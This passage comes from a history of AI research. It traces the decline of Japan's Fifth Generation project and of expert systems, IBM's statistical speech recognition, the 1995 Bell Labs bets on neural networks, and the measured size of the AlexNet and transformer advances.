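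ICOT's programs ran properly only on its own machines, so few outsiders could use them. According to Feigenbaum and Shrobe, the Japanese manufacturers that had sent staff to ICOT lost interest because it produced demonstrations instead of applications that customers wanted, and relied on a language outside the mainstream. Hewitt says in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that Japanese companies refused to turn the hardware into products. ICOT spent the next two years moving its software to ordinary Unix computers. By December 1994, Kumon and Hatazawa were comparing the special machines with a version of KL1 that ran on Unix workstations (*The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines*, 1994).

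The planners were right that AI would need parallel hardware. The neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest ran on graphics chips, which do many calculations at once. But those calculations are arithmetic, and the chips came from a mass market that had nothing to do with logic programming.

### The Western response and the expert-system boom

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and later one of the project's evaluators, did much to spread the Japanese forecast abroad. He pioneered expert systems, such as the medical program Mycin, which apply rules taken from human specialists. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes his campaign to persuade Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the government invested heavily in expert systems. He called for "a kind of space shuttle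 program for the knowledge systems of the future".

The American government responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. Galanos, in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, describes it as a ten-year, $1 billion programme. New laws allowed American companies to do early-stage research together, which led to the MCC consortium. Britain started the Alvey programme, and the European Community started ESPRIT. These programmes were partly reactions to Japan's, so they were not independent evidence that Japan had chosen well, though an observer in 1985 might have seen the spending as broad agreement that knowledge and logic were the future of computing.

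To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change. One expert system, XCON, was already a commercial success. The computer maker DEC used it to turn customers' orders into detailed plans for assembling its computers. The first version had 480 rules. DEC estimated that XCON and a companion system saved it over $40 million a year.

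The rules were expensive to maintain. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Few other companies could afford that, especially since a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages. Expert systems were supposed to replace scarce experts, but companies had to hire these specialists to keep them running. Haigh contrasts this with relational databases, which moved from research labs to start-ups at about the same time. They became standard business software, and Oracle grew into one of the world's most successful companies.

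At the main American AI conference in 1984, Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case for the next five years, in which the military's self-driving vehicles and the Fifth Generation project would fail, start-ups would close, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the word AI. He said some people called this an "AI winter". McDermott thought it unlikely, but much of it happened. DARPA gave up its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, and the market for expert-system software shrank. Companies kept automating decisions with rules, which they now called "business logic".

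The collapse was less complete in Japan. In 1994, Stanford University News Service reported on a study, led by Feigenbaum, of how Japanese industry used expert systems. One company, Sekisui, estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year. Feigenbaum was not a neutral observer, but the example suggests that expert systems could pay off in narrow tasks even after investors lost interest.

### Whether there were two AI winters

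Popular histories often describe two AI winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another beginning in the late 1980s. They usually blame the first on a 1973 report by James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician. Britain's Science Research Council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's lab at Edinburgh, the country's most important centre for AI. Lighthill supported practical automation and computer studies of the brain, but opposed funding a science of machine intelligence that would unite the two.

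In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh tested this account against the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, well into the supposed winter. Membership of the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

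These figures show that interest in AI was growing, but they provide little evidence about funding. A professional society can gain members while the largest laboratories lose grants. It is reasonable to keep the term "first winter" if it refers to those laboratories and to Britain. ARPA had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. In 1973, Congress barred it from funding work without a direct military purpose. Haigh accepts that any slowdown would have hit such places hardest. He adds that their researchers were the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches, which may be why their experience came to be treated as the whole field's. In Britain, Hinton finished his doctorate at Edinburgh after the Lighthill report and, according to Galanos, could not find a job.

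The idea of a general collapse in the 1970s is harder to defend. Haigh considers it unclear whether Lighthill's attack on one laboratory caused cuts in other countries, and the American restrictions were part of a wider change in military funding for science.

The second winter is visible in combined attendance at AI conferences, which fell sharply from its peak in 1986 to a low around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. In South Korea, however, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Progress also continued on tasks people associate with AI, such as speech recognition, which improved throughout the period.

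### How IBM recognised speech by statistics

Many AI researchers thought a computer would have to understand language before it could transcribe speech well. Their textbooks used pairs of sentences such as "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To identify "flies" as a verb in the first and a noun in the second, a program seemed to need to know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. Researchers tried to supply such knowledge as rules but could never write down enough of it.

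IBM took up speech recognition in the 1970s because it wanted new uses for its large mainframe computers. Fred Jelinek, who led the work, joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. He wanted to train a model on examples instead of writing rules about language.

The group used a hidden Markov model. The words are "hidden" because the computer receives only the sound and has to infer them. The simplest version uses the probability that a word would produce the sound the microphone picked up and the probability that the word would follow the one before it.

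Suppose a speaker has said "recognise" and the next word sounds like either "speech" or "beach". In this made-up example, the sound alone slightly favours the wrong word:

| Candidate | Probability of this sound, given the word | Probability of the word after "recognise" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| speech | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| beach | 0.4 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |

The model makes "speech" 15 times as likely as "beach", without any information about what either word means. For a whole sentence, it multiplies the probabilities along each possible word sequence and chooses the sequence with the highest product. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, a ten-word sentence has about 10³⁷ sequences, far too many to check. But if each word depends only on the one before, the computer can work through the sentence from left to right, keeping only the best sequence so far for each possible last word. It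 compares at most 25 million word pairs at each step.

IBM estimated the probabilities for word pairs from text. If "speech" follows "recognise" in 1 percent of cases, its probability after that word is 0.01. Estimating 25 million such probabilities required a great deal of text, and very little existed in electronic form before the web. The group's largest source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases. Even this would provide an average of only four examples for each possible pair, and many pairs would not occur at all.

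By 1984, IBM's system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM. But a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence, so the system was hard to demonstrate and had no practical use. It lacked computing power, which was getting cheaper every year, whereas the specialists who maintained expert systems were getting more expensive.

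In the late 1980s, IBM applied similar statistics to translation, also with great success. Fuchi (1987), in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, still described logic programming as extremely well suited to processing natural language. By about 1992, statistical methods for analysing sentences had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research. By the end of the decade, people could dictate continuous speech to a home computer using Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a commercial program by veterans of the IBM and Carnegie Mellon speech teams.

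### Probability within AI

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, brought probability into symbolic AI itself. Early expert systems mostly treated statements as true or false. Some gave their conclusions a confidence level but calculated it by arbitrary rules. In the mid-1980s, Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which represent uncertain knowledge and update it consistently as evidence arrives.

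A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with probabilities attached. The smallest useful one has a single arrow, for example from an infection to a fever. Suppose 1 percent of patients have an infection that causes a fever in 90 percent of cases, and 10 percent of the other patients also have a fever. Among 1,000 patients, 9 have both the infection and a fever, while 99 have a fever without the infection. A patient with a fever therefore has a 9 in 108 chance of having the infection, or about 8 percent. A simple rule that fever indicates infection does not include how often it is wrong.

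The diagram matters more as the number of variables grows. A program would need 1,023 probabilities to describe every combination of ten yes-or-no facts. If each fact depends directly on at most two others, a network needs no more than 40. People can supply these probabilities from expert knowledge or estimate them from data.

Pearl set out the method in a 1988 book. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, later wrote that leading people from both the logical and neural network camps adopted a probabilistic approach within a few years. Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which soon became the standard one, gave special attention to probability and devoted one of its 27 chapters to neural networks.

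Pearl and IBM used probability differently. Pearl wanted people to define meaningful relationships, so that a system could explain its conclusions. IBM's model contained huge numbers of probabilities, none of which could be used on its own to explain a result. Today's language models are closer to IBM's in this respect, and Pearl has dismissed such methods as "just fitting a curve to data".

### Looking beyond the field's name

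Someone forecasting AI in 1984 would naturally have watched ICOT, the big American laboratories and the AI conferences. The approach that came to dominate language processing was growing largely elsewhere, including in IBM's speech group, which a forecaster could easily have missed. ARPA had classed its own speech research in the 1970s as AI, but IBM did not use the term for Jelinek's work. Pattern recognition had likewise continued under its own name after 1969.

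A forecaster could have avoided this mistake by following a task instead of a field. A list of the best systems for transcribing speech, whatever their makers called them, would have included IBM's. The forecaster would then have seen that IBM's system learned from data and was held back mainly by slow computers. New approaches can also come from inside the field, as Pearl's did. He had made his name in heuristic search, a central topic of symbolic AI.

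Being outside the mainstream did not predict success either. In the early 1990s, many people were excited about artificial life, which included programs that copied themselves and evolved inside a computer. In a 1996 textbook, the philosopher Andy Clark listed it with symbolic AI and neural networks as one of the three main approaches to AI. His list had no separate place for the statistical methods that already led language research. Artificial life soon faded as a movement.

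A forecaster could pick the right technology and still be badly wrong about timing. Jasper Lupo, who led DARPA's 1988 study of neural networks, wrote that they "will provide the next major advance in computing technology". Neural networks did eventually transform AI, but they remained marginal until the 2010s. In the meantime, the gains in speech recognition came mostly from hidden Markov models.

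## The 1995 bets on the future of neural networks

While statistical methods were taking over language processing, neural networks were losing ground within machine learning to a method called the support vector machine. In 1995, Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik, colleagues at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory in New Jersey, bet on the future of neural networks. Jackel led the group whose neural networks read handwritten digits. Vapnik, a mathematician in the same group, had worked on the theory of learning since the 1960s and was the leading advocate of support vector machines. Yann LeCun, who had designed the digit-reading networks, witnessed the bets.

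### What the two men bet

Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why big neural networks trained on large amounts of data worked well. The document required clear conditions and bounds, meaning a mathematical account of when a network will work and the most errors it can make. Vapnik, the colleague best qualified to find such a theory, bet against this, and under the terms he would still win if he found it himself.

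In the second bet, Vapnik predicted that by 2005 no one in their right mind would use neural networks "essentially like those used in 1995", and Jackel disagreed. The stake was a fancy dinner, according to Neuron Makers' *Rejection*, a popular history. *Rejection* gives 2000 as the deadline for both bets, but Hinton, who showed the document in an online course in 2012, gave 2005 for the second.

Each man lost the bet he had proposed. Nobody had the theory by 2000, and people were still using neural networks in 2005. In 2014, LeCun still called the theory of deep learning "a wide open field", in answers collected in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*. Neuron Makers reports that LeCun, who had expected networks to survive without a theory, collected on both bets.

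### What a support vector machine does

A support vector machine learns to sort examples into two classes. If each example is a point on a flat surface and a straight line can separate the classes, many other lines usually can too. Rosenblatt's perceptron stops at the first one it finds. A support vector machine picks the line with the widest margin, which is the distance from the line to the nearest example on either side. Only those nearest examples, the "support vectors", determine where the line goes.

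The machine scores an example by multiplying each of the example's numbers by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. If the nearest examples on the two sides score 1 and −1, the margin is 1/√(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …), where the *w*s are the weights. The widest margin therefore comes from the smallest weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on one side and at most −1 on the other. This problem has a single best solution and no worse ones where a search could get stuck, so standard methods reliably find it.

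A single-layer perceptron cannot compute XOR, because no straight line separates the inputs that should give 1 from those that should give 0. It can if it also receives the product of the inputs, *x*₁*x*₂. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The product replaces the hidden "and" unit of a two-layer network, but a person has chosen it in advance, so the machine still learns only one layer of weights.

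Adding products of pixels as inputs quickly increases the computation required. An image of 16 by 16 pixels has nearly 33,000 products of two pixels and about 180 million products of four. A support vector machine can avoid calculating them through a shortcut called the kernel trick, because it needs only a measure of how similar two examples are. For products of two pixels, it can multiply two images pixel by pixel, add up the results and square the total.

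Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, recalls that Vapnik invented his margin method in the 1960s, and that she suggested combining it with a kernel trick from the same decade. Vapnik resisted at first because the trick came from a competing team at his former institute in Russia. Guyon's husband, Bernhard Boser, who had been building hardware for neural networks, tried the combination anyway in 1991, shortly before the couple left for Berkeley.

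### Why Vapnik's side looked strong

A learning method overfits when it memorises its training examples and then fails on new ones. Vapnik's theory limits how much worse a method can do on new examples from the same source than on its training examples. The limit depends on the method's capacity, which is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. A straight line on a flat surface has a capacity of three. It can divide three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but any four points have at least one labelling that a line can't separate, such as XOR on the corners of a square.

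In one standard version of the theory, there is a 95 percent probability that the error rate on new examples exceeds the training error rate by no more than √((*h*(ln(2*n*/*h*) + 1) + 4.4)/*n*), where *n* is the number of training examples and *h* is the capacity. For a network with a capacity of 10,000 trained on 60,000 examples, that limit is 76 percentage points, so the guarantee is almost useless.

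A wide margin improves the guarantee. If all the examples lie within a distance *R* of a central point and the margin is at least *m*, the capacity is at most *R*²/*m*² + 1, however many numbers describe each example. With a margin one-tenth of *R*, the capacity is at most 101, even if the machine uses 180 million products of pixels. The formula then allows a rise of only 12 percentage points.

Even 12 points is far too loose to predict the performance of a digit reader that misreads about 1 percent of digits. LeCun objected that every such bound, including those for support vector machines, was "terrible and useless in practice", and that sensible engineers tested their systems on examples held back from training. He pointed out that neural networks also have finite capacity, so they had bounds too. Jackel's bet therefore depended on finding a bound tight enough to explain their success.

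Another apparent weakness of networks was that their error can have many local minima, settings of the weights that no small change improves but that may be much worse than the best setting. Two training runs that start from different random weights can end in different minima. A support vector machine gives the same answer every time and needs less expertise to use. LeCun replied that making a network larger than necessary creates many equally good minima that are easy to find, though engineers then have to guard against overfitting.

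In a 1995 essay about refereeing papers for a leading neural network conference, the statistician Leo Breiman listed questions that researchers had largely failed to answer. They included why networks with so many weights do not overfit, how many parameters they effectively have, why back-propagation does not end in a poor local minimum, and when to stop training. Support vector machines had at least a partial answer to each of these. But Breiman was asking why networks avoided failures that theory led people to expect, so his questions showed that the theory was incomplete. That is weak evidence that people would stop using the networks.

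### The networks that read cheques

Meanwhile, LeCun's networks were working. When he joined Bell Labs in 1988, Jackel's group had about 7,000 images of handwritten zip code digits. LeCun told Mitchell in *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the field's history, that his network beat all earlier results on those images within two months.

LeCun used a convolutional network, which applies the same small detector all over an image. A detector that looks at a patch of 5 by 5 pixels needs 25 weights. It fits into a 16-by-16 image in 144 positions, so the network would have to learn 3,600 weights if each position had its own. Sharing the 25 weights also lets the network detect a stroke anywhere in the image once it has learned to detect it in one corner.

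To read a cheque, the system also had to find where one digit ended and the next began. It compared several ways of dividing up the handwriting and chose the most likely sequence of characters. LeCun and his colleagues trained all parts of the system together, giving it the correct sequence but not the position of each character. NCR's commercial cheque-reading machines began using the system in 1996, according to Communications of the ACM. LeCun called it the first commercially viable cheque reader, and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that has supported his work, credits his technology with processing a large percentage of American bank cheques.

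The research stopped despite its commercial success. AT&T broke itself up in 1996, which separated LeCun from the engineers who turned his work into products. NCR got the patents on convolutional networks, although LeCun says nobody there knew what a convolutional network was. LeCun worked on compressing scanned documents for about five years and returned to neural networks in 2002.

By then, support vector machines and other non-neural methods dominated many practical uses of pattern recognition, according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). But in 2003 a convolutional network trained by back-propagation set a record on MNIST, the standard test of digit recognition, with an error rate of 0.4 percent. In an interview reprinted in Liu's *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (2024), the interviewer remembers the Stanford researcher Daphne Koller saying at about that time that the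 best handwriting systems were neural networks, but that they were too ad hoc to be worth focusing on.

### Hinton's explanation of the decline

In his 2012 course, Hinton said the popular explanation for the decline of neural networks in the 1990s was largely wrong. According to that explanation, back-propagation could not make good use of several hidden layers, while support vector machines worked better and had a better theory. Hinton instead blamed computers that were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small, and initial weights that were too small.

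Small weights are a problem because back-propagation multiplies the error signal at each layer by a connecting weight and by the slope of the unit's S-shaped curve, which is at most 0.25. With weights of 1, a signal that passes back through five layers shrinks to at most 0.25⁵, or about a thousandth of its original size. Smaller weights shrink it further, so the early layers hardly learn. Deep networks did fail in the 1990s, but anyone who concluded from this that no deep network could learn was wrong.

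Hinton was a party to this dispute, and his explanation largely clears his own method of blame. His numbers are also rough and changed over time. In a later version, quoted in University of Waterloo lecture slides, he described the computers as millions of times too slow and the datasets as thousands of times too small.

People with less at stake support the main point. Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, tried neural networks as a graduate student after hearing Hinton speak in the early 1980s. His group's network learned XOR, but on its first real problem it ran for two days without settling on an answer, so they went back to knowledge-based systems. In the interview that Liu reprints, Norvig says the biggest change since then is probably computing power. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits the 2012 breakthrough in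 image recognition to a large labelled dataset and to software that let researchers use graphics chips for non-graphics work.

LeCun puts more of the blame on researchers' preferences. He told Mitchell that networks already worked very well in the 1990s, and that people dropped them for methods with easier theory. But he has conceded that convolutional networks had "OK but not great" results on the standard tests of computer vision, apart from faces and handwriting, largely because the training sets were very small. The two explanations are compatible if networks did well where data was plentiful and researchers' preference for theory made them slow to ask what more data would do elsewhere.

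If computers double in speed every 18 months, they become about 100 times faster in ten years and 1,000 times faster in fifteen. By this rough calculation, if networks needed computers at least 1,000 times faster than those of 1995, they would not have shown their full strength until about 2010. Vapnik lost his bet even though its deadline came about five years before that.

### How the wording decided the second bet

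Vapnik lost partly because he had bet that "no one" sensible would use neural networks. A single counterexample was enough to defeat him, and banks were using convolutional networks to read cheques. His broader expectation, that support vector machines would displace neural networks, was much closer to being true among researchers. As late as 2007, the main neural network conference refused to host a workshop on deep learning, so LeCun and his colleagues held it unofficially. Vapnik would probably have won a bet on which method more machine-learning papers used in 2005, but that result would have been a poor guide to the next ten years.

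The phrase "essentially like those used in 1995" mattered less in 2005, because some of the networks in use were direct descendants of LeCun's. It would have mattered more if the bet's deadline had fallen after 2012, when a much larger convolutional network won the image-recognition contest. Karpathy (2022), in *Deep Neural Nets*, found that LeCun's 1989 paper on zip codes "reads remarkably modern" apart from its tiny dataset and its network of about 1,000 neurons. The 2012 network had the same basic layout and also learned by back-propagation, but it used a simpler activation function that did not flatten out for large inputs, and it had new protection against overfitting.

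Jackel would have had the better case, since engineers had changed the parts while keeping the design. In 2012 Hinton mostly blamed the size of the computers and datasets, which supports Jackel. The later version of this explanation helps Vapnik a little more, because it adds that researchers had used the wrong type of curve in their units. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) reports that Vapnik, at a 2015 conference, acknowledged deep learning's practical results but said that it had the flavour of brute force. His view also favours Jackel, because if brute force was the main change, the networks were still essentially those of 1995.

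The same words would be harder to apply to a transformer. It learns by back-propagation, as the networks of 1995 did, but has a different architecture, based on attention. Jackel could argue that it is the same kind of network because it learns the same way, and Vapnik could disagree, citing the architecture.

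## How large the jumps of 2012 and 2017 were

The standard history of AI includes two sudden breaks. In 2012, a convolutional network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The transformer appeared in 2017 and soon displaced the LSTM. Researchers have since measured both jumps. AlexNet's result equaled several years of progress at the earlier rate, although the earlier record is too short to determine how many. The transformer's first scores were only slightly better than the previous best. Its advantage over the LSTM seems to have become very large later, as companies trained bigger models.

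### The ImageNet error rates

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on part of it, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels for each test image, and its "top-5 error" was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The winning error rates up to 2013 come from the organisers' own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the later ones from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

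| Year | Winning method | Top-5 error (%) | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the previous error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 28.2 | | |
| 2011 | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 25.8 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Convolutional networks (Clarifai) | 11.7 | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | Convolutional network (GoogLeNet) | 6.7 | 5.0 | 43% |
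| 2015 | Convolutional network (ResNet) | 3.57 | 3.1 | 47% |

AlexNet's drop was the largest in percentage points, but the error fell by a larger proportion in both 2014 and 2015. In 2015 the winning network also beat a trained person, who gets about 5 percent wrong on this task. The winning error was 2.25 percent in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, reported an error of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. That version of AlexNet had also trained on ImageNet pictures outside the contest's training set. Without them the error was 16.4 percent, so the like-for-like gap was 9.8 points. The runner-up used older methods and did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, which suggests that those methods had stopped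 improving on this test.

### Whether AlexNet was a discontinuity

AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, has looked for cases in which many years of progress arrived at once. Its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses a threshold of ten years of progress at the previous rate, and AlexNet's jump was smaller than that.

The simplest version of the test extends the raw error in a straight line. The error fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, and at that rate it would have reached 23.4 percent in 2012. AlexNet's error was 7 points lower, which is about three extra years of progress. But cutting the error from 50 to 49 percent is easier than cutting it from 2 to 1 percent, so a straight line is probably the wrong trend. AlexNet was about four years ahead if the error normally shrinks by the same proportion each year, and about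 six years ahead if the reciprocal of the error grows by the same amount each year.

All these estimates depend on a trend with only two data points. If the 2010 winner had scored 26.3 percent instead of 28.2, the earlier rate would have been half a point a year, and the first calculation would have made AlexNet an 18-year jump. The test shows that AlexNet was well ahead of the earlier trend, but not whether it should be called a discontinuity.

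The change in what researchers did was much more abrupt. In 2011 the winning team fed hand-designed descriptions of images to support vector machines, the method Vapnik had expected to displace neural networks. In 2013 the vast majority of the 24 teams used deep convolutional networks, and in 2014 almost all did. The field had mostly ignored these networks and then adopted them within about a year, and the standard history gets this part right.

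### A dataset, a graphics chip and an old design

AlexNet combined three things that different people had developed for different reasons. Fei-Fei Li began building the dataset at Princeton in 2007, when she was hardly thinking about neural networks. Her largest earlier dataset had 9,000 images. Understanding AI reports that she and her student Jia Deng first calculated that selecting and labelling the images for the new one would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to two years.

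Nvidia designed its graphics chips for video games. In 2006 it released CUDA, software that let programmers use the chips for other calculations and was aimed at scientific work such as weather simulation. Investors disliked the expense, and Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70 percent by the end of 2008. Krizhevsky and Sutskever trained AlexNet on two of these chips in five to six days, hundreds of times faster than on an ordinary processor. Even if training had been only a hundred times slower, one run would have taken about a year and a half.

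AlexNet's design came from LeNet, LeCun's digit-reading network. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes a "striking resemblance" between the two. The 1998 version of LeNet had seven layers and 60,000 weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million.

Krizhevsky and his colleagues did add some important parts. They replaced the S-shaped curve in each unit with a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs, so it does not shrink the error signal as the old curve did. In one test, a network with ReLUs learned several times faster than the same network with the older curves, and they wrote that they could not otherwise have experimented with such large networks.

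They also had to keep a network with 60 million weights from memorising its 1.2 million training pictures. One method, dropout, switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit can rely on any particular other unit. They also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of each picture, which multiplied the number of training images by 2,048, although the copies were very similar.

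Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the effects of some smaller changes. Balancing the activity of neighbouring units cut the top-5 error by 1.2 points, overlapping the regions that the network summarises cut it by 0.3, and doubling the network's width to fill a second chip cut it by 1.2. These add up to less than 3 of the 9.8 points by which AlexNet beat the runner-up. Nobody can divide the rest neatly among the dataset, the chips and the design, because each was of little use without the others. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint, the three researchers called their result an "overdue paradigm shift", but they blamed the earlier failures of deep networks on shortages of data and computing power, as Hinton had in his 2012 course.

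The original AlexNet paper predicted that its results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics chips] and bigger datasets". Computing budgets did grow enormously, but designs also improved. For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained a series of later networks only until each one matched AlexNet's accuracy. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less computation than AlexNet, and the best network of 2019 needed 44 times less, which is a halving about every 16 months. The 44-fold figure is inexact because AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy two-thirds of the way through training, and stopping it there would have reduced the gain to 30 times. The calculation also leaves out AlexNet's own advance in reaching that accuracy first.

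### What the transformer took from earlier networks

By the time AlexNet won, people were also using recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, for language. To translate a sentence, one network processed it word by word and compressed it into a list of numbers, which was the same length for a sentence of 50 words as for a sentence of five. A second network then produced the translation from that list.

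In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed this bottleneck by adding attention, which let their system draw on every word of the original when choosing each word of the translation. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reported that a version of attention improved translations between English and German by 5.0 BLEU points. BLEU measures how closely a program's wording matches human translations, on a scale from 0 to 100.

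A mechanism related to attention also dates from 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber described a network that learns to change the weights of a second network while processing its input. These "fast weights" act as a short-term memory, and one way of updating them is mathematically equivalent to a simple form of linear attention. The transformer paper does not cite Schmidhuber's work, which is therefore better evidence that the idea was available early than that the Google team used it.

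*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes the transformer's central operation as identical to an existing method, "dot-product attention", except for one added division. A transformer multiplies two lists of numbers, the query and the key, to score relevance, and a third list, the value, holds the information it mixes in. The new version divides each score by the square root of the length of the query and key lists before turning the scores into weights that add up to 1.

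For lists of 64 numbers, that means dividing by 8. Suppose two tokens have scores of 16 and 0. After the division the scores are 2 and 0. Since *e*² is about 7.4 and *e*⁰ is 1, the tokens get weights of 88 and 12 percent. Without the division, the first token would outweigh the second by nearly nine million to one. A small change in either score would then barely affect the weights, so back-propagation would provide very little information about how to adjust the scores.

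The transformer's bold step was to remove the recurrent network and keep the attention. Even this had a precedent, a 2016 model by Ankur Parikh and colleagues that used attention without a recurrent network. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of those colleagues, then proposed the same replacement for the transformer. The transformer also used ReLUs and dropout, as AlexNet had, and the shortcut connections of ResNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2015.

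### The translation scores of 2017

Vaswani and colleagues tested two sizes of transformer on two standard translation tasks. The table compares them with four earlier systems. An ensemble combines several separately trained models, which usually improves the score but multiplies the computation needed. Training computation is in units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| System | English to German (BLEU) | English to French (BLEU) | Cost, German | Cost, French |
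|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 39.92 | 23 | 140 |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional network | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 | 150 |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 180 | 1,100 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 77 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

The big transformer beat the previous best system, a convolutional ensemble, by 2.0 points in German and 0.5 in French. One passage of the paper gives its French score as 41.0, which would put it behind both the convolutional and the LSTM ensembles. The gains were useful but smaller than the 5.0 points that Luong and his colleagues got from attention two years earlier, though they had compared it with a weaker system. The standard history leaves out the convolutional model, which had already caught up with the LSTM by processing all the words of a sentence in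 parallel.

The transformer's clearest advantage was that it needed less computation, but the size of that advantage depends on the comparison. In German translation, the base transformer outscored the GNMT ensemble with 55 times less computation, the single GNMT model with 7 times less, and the single ConvS2S model with 3 times less.

Hernandez and Brown instead compared how much computation systems needed to reach equal performance. They estimated that a transformer needed 61 times less than a leading recurrent system of 2014 without attention, but only 9 times less than GNMT, a recurrent system with attention. The two comparisons are at different levels of performance, so one figure can't simply be divided by the other. Still, they suggest that a good part of the improvement came from better recurrent networks, before the transformer arrived.

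### An advantage that grows with computation

A compute-equivalent gain is how many times less computation a new method needs to match an old one's performance. People usually give it as a single number, which assumes the gain is the same for small and large models.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the efficiency gain from a new method as a function of compute, *f*(*C*). If the old method uses *C* operations, the new one matches its performance with *C*/*f*(*C*). If *f*(*C*) is always 2, the new method needs half as many operations at every scale. If *f*(*C*) rises with *C*, the new method saves a larger share of operations at larger scales.

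To find out which kind of gain the transformer offered, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step, separately for each design. They compared the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. A loss of 5.3 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of *e*^(−5.3), or about 0.5 percent. Text is never fully predictable, so some loss is unavoidable. They put this amount at 1.9 and measured only the loss above it.

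To reach 3.4 above this floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. To reach 2.5 above it, which is better performance, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to 2017 computing budgets gave the transformer an advantage of about 77 times.

The transformer's advantage grows because the two curves have different slopes. In both designs, the loss above the floor falls as a power of the computation, *C*^(−0.067) for the LSTM and *C*^(−0.093) for the transformer. To get from 3.4 to 2.5, the LSTM needs (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067), or about 98 times more computation, while the transformer needs (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.093), or about 27 times more. The LSTM's computation grows 3.6 times as much, which raises the advantage from 7.9 to roughly 29.

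Setting the two power laws equal shows that the transformer's advantage, *f*(*C*), grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about *C*^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget therefore multiplies the advantage by about 1.9. The LSTM reached the first loss level with about 10¹⁶ operations. By the same rule, the transformer would have been only about twice as efficient at an LSTM budget of 10¹⁴, and the advantage would have disappeared at around 10¹³. Because large models are expensive, researchers normally try new designs on small ones first, where a growing advantage like this is smallest.

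Most other improvements had little effect on the slope. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" transformer without four refinements that came after the original design, and its slope was 0.089 instead of 0.093. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, also made little difference.

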